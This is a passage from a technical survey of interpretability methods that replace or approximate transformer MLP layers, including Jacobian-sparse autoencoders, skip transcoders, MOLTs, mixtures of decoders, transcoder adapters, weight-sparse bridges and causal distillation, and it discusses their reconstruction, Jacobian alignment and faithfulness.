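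Several methods penalise a Jacobian to make it sparse, and they are easily confused with Jacobian matching. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains two sparse autoencoders together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, with the original MLP kept between them. The method takes the derivative of each output feature with respect to each input feature and adds the sum of the absolute values to the loss. With $k$ features active on each side, at most $k^2$ of these derivatives are nonzero, which keeps the calculation manageable. This should produce a pair of dictionaries in which each output feature depends on only a few input features.

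The Jacobian sparsity penalty has no target matrix. It pushes every derivative towards zero, even where the original layer has a real dependence, and relies on reconstruction to preserve the derivatives that matter. In the absolute-value model, it would favour memorising $p$, which Jacobian matching penalises. Faithful dictionaries represent $p$ with three input features and three output features, joined by three derivatives of 1, whereas dictionaries with a dedicated feature for $p$ on each side need only one such derivative.

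The practical gains from sparsity have also been uneven. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tested Jacobian sparse autoencoders on a four-layer toy language model with 216,000 parameters. The researchers removed connections between features in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's predictions deteriorated. Across the MLP layers, the Jacobian version improved the total score by 8.5% over ordinary TopK autoencoders, but it was better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. They also could not train it effectively across whole transformer blocks, where attention lies between the two dictionaries.

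Sparsely connected transcoders learn a mask that permanently removes most of the connections between features. Each feature then depends on the same few earlier features on every input, which is a stricter condition than in a Jacobian sparse autoencoder, whose connections can differ between tokens. Fixed connections make circuits easier to read, but they can still be the wrong ones, so training needs a separate term to keep the sparse computation close to the original.

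## Replacing features with sparse linear transforms

An ordinary transcoder's Jacobian has limited rank because each feature reads one direction and writes one fixed vector. Another remedy is to replace these features with units that multiply the input by a matrix. Each unit can then respond to many input directions at once and write in a direction that depends on the input.

### One linear map, always active

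The simplest version is the design of the skip PLTs described earlier, which adds a single linear map to the features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, call it a skip transcoder:

$$f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_2$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ acts on every token. The replacement layer's Jacobian is $W_{\text{skip}}$ plus the outer products of the active features, so it can have full rank. Paulo and colleagues think the matrix reproduces the linear part of the original layer, so the features can represent the rest.

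The table gives results for Pythia-160M with 32,768 features per layer. The loss increase is how much worse the language model predicts text with the substitute in place. The detection score is how often a second model, given a written explanation of a feature, correctly judges whether a passage activates that feature.

| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss increase, 32 active | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
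| Loss increase, 64 active | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Detection score, 32 active | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Detection score, 64 active | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |

The skip transcoder does best in every row, but part of the gap may come from poor training of the ordinary transcoder. Doubling the number of active features should have lowered the ordinary transcoder's loss, but it raised it. The results on three other models cover only skip transcoders and sparse autoencoders, so they don't isolate the effect of the matrix.

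The detection scores also apply only to the features. Nobody has scored $W_{\text{skip}}$, which computes part of the layer's output on every token, and Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work.

The better reconstruction doesn't always improve other measures. On GPT-2, it didn't significantly improve the replacement score. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a skip matrix to their pruned neurons, FVU fell, but the model's next-token probabilities came no closer to the original model's. They had already trained another linear correction partly on those probabilities, which may have left little room for improvement.

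A skip matrix can also change which features a transcoder learns. For any number $z$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=z+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$$

Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and is active on 90% of tokens. A skip transcoder can compute $z$ with its skip matrix and bias, then add a learned feature for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The output and Jacobian are identical on every input, but the feature is active exactly when the original neuron isn't. Because the feature is active on only 10% of tokens, a sparsity penalty favours this version. Whether real skip transcoders learn such reversed features is unknown, but the example shows that even a perfect Jacobian match doesn't guarantee recovering the original units when the replacement model includes a free linear map.

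### A sparse mixture of transforms

$W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same on every input, while an MLP's Jacobian changes from one input to the next. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, therefore train many linear maps and activate only a few on each token. Their preliminary update from Anthropic calls the resulting layer a MOLT:

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

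The gate $\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)$ works like a transcoder feature's encoder, with a direction $e_t$, an offset $b_t$ and an activation function $\phi$. It scales $U_tV_tx$, which varies with the input, whereas a transcoder feature scales a fixed decoder vector. $V_t$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $U_t$ expands these into an output, so the rank of the transform is at most $r$. A small $r$ reduces the number of weights. In a model with 2,560-dimensional vectors, a full matrix has about 6.6 million weights, and a transform of rank 32 has about 164,000.

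Consider again the layer $y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at the input $(1,1)$, where one transcoder feature could give the right output only by mixing the two inputs. A single transform with $e=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $b=0$ and $UV$ equal to the identity has an activation of 1 and also writes $(1,1)$. With a ReLU gate, the product rule gives its Jacobian as

$$J=a\,UV+(UVx)\,e^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac32&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac32\end{pmatrix}$$

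This matrix has rank 2, although only one unit is active. Its alignment with the original Jacobian is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the mixed feature.

The squared error, however, is 1 in both cases. A small change to the input also changes the strength of the gate, so the transform responds too strongly, and cosine similarity is mostly insensitive to this. A gate that is less sensitive to the input, with $e=(0.05,0.05)$ and $b=-0.9$, reduces the squared error to 0.01. But with a ReLU, this gate is barely selective, because it is open whenever $x_1+x_2$ exceeds −18. A JumpReLU threshold could make the gate selective while keeping its sensitivity low.

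The training loss is the same as a transcoder's, except that the sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the Frobenius norm $\|U_tV_t\|_F$ (the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries) in place of the decoder norm. A transform that acts with equal strength along $r$ directions has a norm $\sqrt r$ times that of a rank-one transform of the same strength, so at rank 512 the penalty before any tanh is only about 23 times as high. The loss therefore penalizes one large transform less than several small ones that together have the same effect, which is similar to the reduced penalty on extra decoders in a CLT.

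Lindsey, Chen and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku by mixing transforms of different ranks. For each transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32. Mixed ranks did better than a single rank with the same total number of parameters, though the team hadn't fully explored the possibilities. Each set of 31 transforms has about as many parameters as 2,576 transcoder features, or about 83 per transform.

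### The lookup table for addition

Addition is the motivating case for MOLT. Anthropic's transcoders represented it with features for individual facts, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. These features are accurate, but this approach needs a separate feature for every combination and obscures whatever the features have in common.

Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them. Suppose a model stores the last digit $n$ as a point on a circle at an angle of $36n$ degrees. Adding 9 is then a rotation by 324 degrees. It moves 6 from 216 degrees to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5. The same rotation works for every starting digit. A MOLT could use one transform that is active when the second number ends in 9 and rotates the first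 number's digit. A rotation in a plane has rank 2, so ten small transforms could replace a table of 100 features.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues think this inefficiency is serious in practice, because capturing all of a model's computation with lookup features might require an astronomical number of them. Their reconstruction and Jacobian results don't show whether a MOLT learns rotations like these.

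Transcoders also don't always break addition into a table. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues had traced the addition of ordinary numbers to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, organised by periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and found features with those periods in all three. Most of these features closely matched one of the neurons.

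They then took one of these transcoders, which has about 131,000 features, removed the selected features' contributions from the layer's output, and measured how often the model still added correctly:

| Removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 selected features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that best match neurons | 75.2% |

Removing the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. That's hard to reconcile with the table, where removing them together with the 63 lowers accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. Each group may partly compensate for the loss of the other.

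The Llama result is mixed evidence for MOLT. It supports the idea that the model adds with a periodic structure instead of a list of facts. But the layer does this with neurons that each write in one fixed direction, so a rotation would be a summary of what many neurons do together.

### Error and alignment at equal sparsity

To compare reconstruction, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with matching parameter counts on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They increased compute fourfold at a time, doubling both the number of parameters and the number of training steps. At a given L0, the MOLTs had much lower squared error. Even the smallest MOLT did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute.

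The largest transcoders had about 10 million features. By the parameter counts above, the smallest MOLTs would have had fewer than 4,000 transforms. The transcoders' error was also levelling off as compute grew, while the MOLTs' error wasn't. The team warns that poor tuning might explain the transcoders' plateau.

Comparing at equal L0 favors MOLTs, because a transform of rank 512 counts as one unit. At an L0 of 20, transforms of average size would use as many parameters as 1,660 transcoder features, and the true figure is probably higher because the team found that high-rank transforms tend to be active more often. MOLTs do have an advantage in training compute, but it is unclear how much of their sparsity advantage would remain at equal active rank, since the update doesn't report that comparison.

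The team measured Jacobian alignment on the 18-layer research model from *Circuit Tracing* and has not repeated the test on Haiku. At the same L0, MOLTs had substantially higher alignment than transcoders. Alignment fell as the transcoders got larger but stayed more stable for MOLTs. If this pattern holds elsewhere, training a larger transcoder can lower its error while making its responses less like the original layer's.

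Lindsey, Chen and colleagues attribute the MOLTs' higher alignment to rank, but rank can't be the whole explanation. Small and large transcoders with the same L0 have the same cap on rank, so the cap doesn't explain why alignment fell as transcoders got larger. In the late layers of Gemma 3, the original neurons match the Jacobian better than a transcoder does at equal rank, so the transcoders' directions must also be worse.

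The growth of specialised features might explain the decline. In Gemma 3 4B, nearly all of a transcoder's alignment comes from features that closely match single neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski widened TopK transcoders at one layer from about 32,000 to 1 million features, keeping 64 active, the share of activations from these neuron features fell from 25% to 13%. If the features that replaced them contribute as little to alignment as non-neuron features usually do, total alignment should fall. But they measured alignment only on JumpReLU transcoders, and in their own JumpReLU runs the neuron features' share stayed near 47% as width grew. The decline may therefore depend on the training method as well as size.

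### Reading a transform

To understand a transform, a researcher has to work out when it is active and what it does to its input. Researchers can work out when it is active by reading the passages on which its gate opens, and Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found these conditions about as interpretable as those of transcoder features. For example, one high-rank transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text.

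Working out what a transform does is harder. A transcoder feature has one decoder vector, which researchers can inspect directly. A transform has no fixed output direction, so it needs a separate set of features to describe what goes in and what comes out. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream just before and just after the MOLT layer. With the transform's activation $a_t$ held fixed, an earlier feature with activation $a_s$ and decoder $d_s$ contributes

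$$a_s\,a_t\,(e_j\cdot U_tV_t\,d_s)$$

to the input of a later feature with encoder $e_j$. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it for every pair of features.

With 10,000 features on each side, each transform has 100 million feature pairs. The team ranked the pairs by strength and found the results difficult to interpret. They suspect interference, meaning that features share directions in a crowded space, so the weights connect many pairs that never matter in practice. Transcoders have the same problem, and the usual response is to look only at connections active on a particular prompt.

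The team therefore had more success with attribution graphs. In these graphs, the nodes are sparse autoencoder features, and each edge is labelled with the transforms it passes through. A transform, like an attention head, moves information without itself being a concept. Some transforms performed recognisable computations. Others carried many edges but responded only to common words such as "is" or "Assistant", which explains little. In one case, a France feature activated a Paris feature through a transform that was itself about France, so the transform added no information.

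The team acknowledges that such graphs are "somewhat more unwieldy" than transcoder graphs. The extra dictionaries also introduce errors, so a MOLT's lower error doesn't guarantee that features explain more of the whole circuit. A graph that holds the gates fixed also doesn't show why a transform was active.

The team has not yet explored using the dictionaries' errors to find concepts that the dictionaries missed. A concept may be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to learn a feature for it, but still result from applying a common transform to a common feature. Splitting the error into pairs of transforms and features could reveal such concepts.

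### Full rank from shared parameters

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a closely related layer at about the same time. Their Mixture of Decoders (MxD) has many linear maps, called experts, and a TopK gate that selects a few for each token. Unlike MOLT's transforms, the experts don't act on the layer's input directly. They act on a dense set of hidden units $z$, as numerous as the original MLP's neurons:

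$$f(x)=\sum_n a_n W_n^{\top}z,\qquad W_n=D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$$

All experts share the matrix $D$. Expert $n$ rescales its output coordinates by the numbers in $c_n$, and as long as none of those numbers is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$. For GPT-2, 21,490 independent experts would need about 51 billion decoder weights, but sharing $D$ reduces this to 19 million. Each expert then has only 768 decoder weights of its own, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse each output coordinate but can't produce a map unrelated to $D$.

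Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers on four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, matching the number of parameters in MxDs and transcoders. MxDs preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders at every sparsity level, and their normalised squared error was up to ten times lower. MxDs also beat skip transcoders, which had slightly more parameters. On 34 tests of whether single units detect known concepts, such as a news article's topic, MxDs were competitive with transcoders. Steering the models with individual MxD experts worked about as well as with transcoder features.

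The dense hidden units make the reconstruction results hard to interpret. Suppose $z$ copies the original MLP's neurons, $D$ copies its output weights, and one expert is always active with every entry of $c_n$ equal to 1. This MxD is the original MLP, so it has zero error, perfect Jacobian alignment and an L0 of 1 without explaining anything about how the MLP works.

Trained MxDs don't go that far, since their experts do specialise. But Oldfield and colleagues found that one shared expert naturally emerges to perform a common base transformation, and that performance is similar however few experts are active. One would expect both findings if the dense part computes much of the output. The team treats accurate reconstruction as some evidence of faithfulness, and their main experiments don't compare Jacobians.

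Lindsey, Chen and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms encourage narrower, more readable roles than the shared full-rank transforms do, but they hadn't compared the two designs.

### Same mechanism or looser fit

MOLT's training loss doesn't include a term for matching the Jacobian, so its alignment results are an independent check of the layer's faithfulness.

Still, a flexible layer can pass this check without computing its outputs the way the original does. A replacement that predicts outputs accurately across many neighbouring inputs must also have roughly the right slopes, so some of the MOLTs' higher alignment could follow from their lower error. Comparing MOLTs and transcoders at equal reconstruction error, instead of equal L0, would help show how much of the difference in alignment comes from lower error.

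An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows that a replacement model can approximate a layer's outputs without reproducing its mechanism. They trained gated MLPs to copy the outputs of one MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture as the original and no sparsity penalty. An original neuron counted as recovered if its input and output weights closely matched those of a neuron in the copy. At full width, the copy had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 2.3% but recovered only 73% of the original neurons. At an eighth of the width, the FVU was still only 15%, but the copy recovered fewer than 1% of them.

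A MOLT isn't meant to recover individual neurons, so failing to recover them wouldn't necessarily count against it. A transform active on Spanish text might correctly summarise what hundreds of neurons do together on that text. Researchers could then use it to predict how the layer responds to a change in its input, but not the effect of deleting one of the neurons. To show that the summary is correct, the transform would have to predict the original layer's response to large input changes as well as the small ones that Jacobians cover.

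No extension or independent replication of MOLT seems to have appeared by October 2026. A network with a known mechanism would provide a cleaner test than the models used so far. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built so that each MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The average cosine similarity to these vectors was 53% higher for a transcoder's decoders than for a sparse autoencoder's. Training a MOLT on the same model would show whether its transforms group neurons that work together or combine unrelated ones because that lowers the loss.

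## Matching hidden states while the replacement runs

Researchers usually train transcoders, CLTs and MOLTs on activations recorded from the original model, so each replacement layer receives its true input during training, however inaccurate the earlier layers are. When the assembled replacement runs by itself, each layer after the first receives input based on the earlier layers' approximations, and the errors build up, as they did in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer replacement.

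The alternative is to train the assembled replacement while it runs on its own hidden states. Training can then reduce the accumulated error directly, but later layers can also learn to compensate for errors in earlier ones. Suppose the residual stream should hold the value 1 after layer 1, and layer 2 doubles its input and adds the result to the stream, giving $1+2=3$. The replacement for layer 1 is slightly too weak and leaves 0.9. If layer 2's replacement was trained on true inputs, it adds 1.8, for a total of 2.7. If it was trained inside the assembled replacement, it can learn to add 2.1. The total is correct, but layer 2's replacement no longer doubles its input.

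### Three kinds of loss term

Write $h^\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ of the original model and $\hat h^\ell$ for the same stream when the replacement runs by itself. The simplest term compares only the predicted next-token probabilities, $p$ in the original and $\hat p$ in the replacement:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{\hat p_t}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. It does not directly constrain the layers in between.

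A hidden-state term does constrain them. It adds up the squared error in the stream after each layer, relative to the stream's size:

$$\sum_\ell \frac{\|\hat h^\ell-h^\ell\|^2}{\|h^\ell\|^2}$$

In the example, this term penalises layer 1 for leaving the hidden state at 0.9. But it also rewards layer 2 for compensating, because adding 2.1 makes the error after that layer zero.

Hybrid runs start in one model and finish in the other. If $M^\ell$ is layer $\ell$ of the original and $\hat M^\ell$ is its replacement, the two losses for a switch after layer $\ell$ are:

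$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,M^L\cdots M^{\ell+1}(\hat h^\ell)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\hat M^L\cdots \hat M^{\ell+1}(h^\ell)\big)$$

The left-hand loss tests whether the original's later layers can use the replacement's state. The right-hand loss gives the replacement's later layers a true state, which exposes simple compensation for earlier errors. If layer 2 adds 2.1 by multiplying an input of 0.9 by 2.33, it will add 2.33 to a true input of 1, and the total will be too high. A more flexible layer could still pass by adding 2.1 to an input of 0.9 and 2 to an input of 1, but its output would then fall as its input rises, the opposite of what the original layer does. On varied data, this compensation works only if layer 1's errors are predictable from the stream.

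A model with $L$ layers has $2^L$ possible combinations of original and replacement layers, or about 268 million for 28 layers. Training on runs with a single switch covers only a small fraction of them.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on later layers

The concern that a model could reach the right output by another route arose earlier with sparse autoencoders. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted a sparse autoencoder into the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 small. They trained it to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, since an ordinary autoencoder can waste features on details that hardly affect what the model does.

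The team worried that such an autoencoder might rely on a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else, or doesn't use at all. One version therefore also had to match the original activations at every later layer. It didn't have to match them at the layer where it was inserted, so it could still drop information that later layers don't use. The table compares three autoencoders with roughly similar effects on the model's predictions. A feature counts as live if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

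| | Ordinary | Predictions only | Predictions and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features (L0) | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Live features | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in prediction loss | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |

The version trained only on predictions had much larger errors at later layers, and its features differed greatly between random seeds. Many sets of features seem to give the same predictions through different computations. With the added term, errors at later layers were close to those of the ordinary autoencoder, and different seeds gave similar features.

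The added term slightly reduces accuracy. At a similar L0, prediction loss rose by 0.124 with the term and 0.099 without it, though Braun and colleagues consider the two versions about equally good over the whole range of settings. Automated interpretability scores were no worse than for ordinary autoencoders. Both kinds of end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

These experiments had an advantage that a full replacement lacks. The team froze the original model's layers after the autoencoder, so those layers could not learn to compensate for the autoencoder's errors.

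### Transcoder adapters

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained transcoders in every layer together, though on an easier target than a whole MLP. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version that other developers had fine-tuned to write out long chains of reasoning. Hu's team kept the base model's MLPs and trained a transcoder $T^\ell$ in each layer to supply what fine-tuning had changed:

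$$\mathrm{MLP}^\ell_{\text{tuned}}(x)\approx \mathrm{MLP}^\ell_{\text{base}}(x)+T^\ell(x)$$

Everything outside the MLPs came from the fine-tuned model. Each of the 28 layers had 8,192 ReLU features that wrote only to that layer. The full loss was

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{output}}+\mathcal L_{\text{hidden}}+\mathcal L_{\text{replacement}\to\text{original}}+\mathcal L_{\text{original}\to\text{replacement}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i$$

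The first four terms are described above and have equal weights. The last is a sparsity penalty. Hybrid runs for every layer would have taken too much compute, so at each training step the team picked one layer at random and switched models only there.

They then ran the assembled replacement on 5 million tokens written by the fine-tuned model and counted how often its most likely next token differed. They also let it answer benchmark questions at length and cut off any response that degenerated into repetition.

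| MLPs in the replacement | Different top token | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Base MLPs alone | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Base MLPs + adapter, L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Base MLPs + adapter, L0 of 10 | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Base MLPs after ordinary fine-tuning | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The bottom row is a practical limit, which Hu and colleagues obtained by retraining the MLPs themselves, with no sparsity penalty, to match the fine-tuned model's predictions. The remaining 8.5% probably reflects differences in data, since they had neither DeepSeek's transcripts nor as much data as DeepSeek used.

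L0 here is an average per layer, so an L0 of 0.1 means about three active features per token in the whole model. Those features close about three quarters of the gap between the base MLPs and the retrained ones, and an L0 of 10 closes nearly all of it. However, small errors matter more over thousands of tokens, and the sparsest adapter degenerated into repetition ten times as often as the retrained MLPs.

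The low L0 also depends on leaving the base MLPs in place. These MLPs are dense and unexplained, and they do most of the computation. In Hu and colleagues' attribution graphs, the effect of one adapter feature on another can pass through several base MLPs, and the graph doesn't show any intermediate step those MLPs compute.

To check for compensation between layers, Hu and colleagues swapped the first $k$ adapter layers, the last $k$, or a single one into the fine-tuned model. Predictions were always closer to the fine-tuned model's than with every layer swapped, and they improved steadily as more of the original layers were restored. If the adapter layers relied on one another to cancel errors, separating them should have made predictions worse, so Hu and colleagues take the result as a sign that each adapter layer approximates its own target independently.

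The hybrid losses train directly for swapping the first or last $k$ layers, so success on those swaps is weaker evidence than it seems. The adapters also passed a fairer test, swapping a single layer, which requires two switches between models when training used only one.

The team's only ablation of the loss removed the hybrid terms. Hidden-state errors stayed very low, but predictions under partial replacement became substantially worse, especially when adapter layers replaced the last $k$ layers. In those runs, the adapter layers receive true states instead of the approximate ones they were trained on, so this result would be expected if they had learned to compensate for errors in the approximate states. A low hidden-state error therefore doesn't guarantee that the layers work separately. The team didn't ablate the hidden-state term itself, so we can't tell how much it contributes once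 the hybrid terms are included.

Hu and colleagues also traced the fine-tuned model's habit of writing "Wait" and reconsidering to 5,623 features, 2.4% of the total. Most of these directly promote words of hesitation, and the rest are active on fixed formatting in the prompt. Deleting these features from the adapter reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of responses. Adding only them to the base MLPs brought the habit back.

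Those experiments show what the features do in the replacement. To test the fine-tuned model, the team subtracted the same features' contributions from its activations. Subtracting them at full strength made the model's output incoherent, which the team attributes to unfamiliar inputs to the encoders. Subtracting them at half strength shortened responses with only a slight loss of accuracy. The features therefore affect the fine-tuned model in the expected direction, but the failure at full strength suggests that they don't correspond closely to separable parts of it.

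### Bridges to a weight-sparse model

The hybrid losses come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), where the replacement is a whole second language model, including attention. In the sparsest of these models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes its connections easier to follow. To use such a model to describe an existing dense one, Gao and colleagues train the sparse model alongside a set of bridges.

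A bridge translates between the two models' hidden states before each attention or MLP block. Its encoder $f_i$ turns the dense state into a sparse one, and its decoder $g_i$ does the reverse. The training terms resemble those for adapters, with a translation at each switch. One term is the error in translating states in both directions:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{\text{dense}}),\,h_i^{\text{sparse}}\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{\text{sparse}}),\,h_i^{\text{dense}}\big)$$

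NMSE is the normalised squared error. Two further terms compare the dense model's predictions with those of runs that switch from dense to sparse or from sparse to dense. The sparse model also keeps its ordinary objective of predicting text.

The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks, using four-layer models trained on Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quote that opened it. The researchers found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotes, changed it from its double-quote value to its single-quote value, and translated the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. In the other task, a similar change made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, as it would after "while True", though the effect was weaker.

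These results show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects the expected choice. Each test changed one channel late in the network and let the dense model's own layers compute the output from there, so the tests don't establish that the dense model computes the quote type by the same steps. A simple classifier trained on the dense model's activations might have found a similar direction. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

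It also requires by far the most compute of the remedies. Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect to interpret a frontier model fully this way, and suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception.

### Unfaithful circuits from pruning

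Most of Gao and colleagues' circuits come from pruning, a separate step that doesn't involve bridges. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and channels) that can still perform the task while every other node is held at its average value.

In 2026 a researcher repeated this procedure on models trained on simple English stories and reported the results informally. The circuits were small and looked interpretable, but several were unfaithful to the full model. In one test, the researcher replaced the task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name with the nonsensical task of choosing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the original task. The search had apparently assembled a new computation from parts of the model.

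Another test used sentences with two people, in which the last word should be "him" or "her" to match the first person. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81% of prompts in which both people had the same gender, so it doesn't use that rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were wrong on almost all of the same-gender prompts. Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. For example, one node was active on male names in the full model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.

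The replication set unused nodes to zero instead of their average. This usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that it made them less faithful, so the original circuits may be more faithful than these. Gao and colleagues also have some direct evidence that their circuits are faithful. Their circuit for counting brackets averages a signal over the whole text, so a long list should weaken the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model made those mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. However, Gao and colleagues accept that fixing nodes at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

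The replication doesn't test bridges, and its author says it has little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. In the bridge experiments, pruning only helped the team choose a channel to change. The team then made that change in the dense model, where a badly chosen channel would probably have had no useful effect. But explaining a dense model with a pruned circuit requires the circuit to match the sparse model and the sparse model to match the dense one. The replication casts doubt on the first match, and two steering experiments are weak evidence for the second.

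Some evidence for weight-sparse models doesn't rely on task circuits. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated method that explains when a single weight matters across the whole training distribution and checks the explanation on new data. By this method, 17% to 35% of nonzero weights were interpretable in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones.

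### The same hidden states from a different computation

If training succeeds completely, the replacement's hidden states equal the original's after every layer on every training input. If each replacement layer reads only the current stream, all the hybrid runs are then identical to the original run, and their losses are also zero. Ordinary layer-by-layer training has the same solution, because if the states match before and after an MLP, its replacement adds the right output. Training on the assembled run changes how a replacement distributes its errors, but it doesn't rule out any computation that is already exact on the training data.

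A replacement can match the hidden states and still perform the wrong computation. A datapoint feature and the four-entry lookup table that could replace the Boolean circuit's second layer both produce the correct state after their layer. We can't tell from the hidden states that the table ignores the first layer's results, because the stream contains both those results and the original inputs, and the two are always consistent.

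We would learn more about a CLT from hybrid runs. In the unfaithful CLT for the Boolean circuit, only the first layer has active features. If we run the original's first layer followed by only the CLT's second layer, no active feature writes the answer, and the hybrid fails on all four true inputs. A loss based on such runs would penalise the skipped step. It would equally penalise a feature that correctly spans both layers, because switching models between layers would also cut off that feature's later write.

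### Matching the effects of interventions

To distinguish computations that agree on ordinary inputs, training has to create states that ordinary inputs don't produce. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, do this with interchange interventions. They run a network on a base input $b$, but set one internal state $V$ to the value it takes on a different, source input $s$. They make the corresponding swap in a simple program that describes the intended computation, and train the network to give the program's answer:

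$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathcal C_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b),\;\mathcal N_{V'\leftarrow V'(s)}(b)\Big)$$

$\mathcal C$ is the program, $\mathcal N$ is the network, and $V'$ is the part of the network that the researchers have matched with $V$.

A tiny network for logical AND shows why this is stricter than matching outputs. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two hidden units are

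$$u_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad u_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $u_1+u_2-1$ is positive, which is correct on all four inputs. In the intended program, $u_1$ represents the first input and $u_2$ the second. Suppose the base input is $(0,1)$, the source input is $(1,0)$, and we replace the base's $u_1$ with the source's. Both variables in the program are then true, so it outputs "true". But the network computes $0.45+0.5-1=-0.05$ and outputs "false", because each unit also depends slightly on the other input.

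In Geiger and colleagues' example, the network has perfect ordinary accuracy, but six of the 32 possible swaps give a wrong answer, so its accuracy under interventions is 81.25%. A single training update on one of these six swaps corrects them all. Geiger and colleagues also prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the program correctly predicts the effect of every such swap, though only for the internal states that the researchers chose to match.

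In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) replaced the program with a teacher network, the 12-layer language model BERT. The students had three or six layers. The team paired student layers with teacher layers, made the same swaps in both networks, and trained the student to give the teacher's output. Standard distillation, which already included a loss on final hidden states, gave the six-layer student a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.69, and the best version of causal distillation lowered it to 13.45. The students were ordinary dense networks and the reported gains are in performance, so the results don't show how well the method would make a sparse replacement's circuits match the original's.

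*Causal Distillation* requires choosing which layers correspond. A replacement model makes this easier, because its residual stream has the same layers and directions as the original's. The result still depends on how much of the stream researchers swap. In the Boolean circuit, let the base be $(1,1,-1,-1)$, where the answer is false, and the source $(1,-1,1,-1)$, where it is true. If researchers swap the whole stream after layer 1, they replace both the inputs and the intermediate results, so the lookup table gives the same output as the original. If they swap only the first layer's output, the base inputs stay in place. The original's second layer then outputs "true" from the new intermediate results, while the lookup table uses the base inputs and outputs "false".

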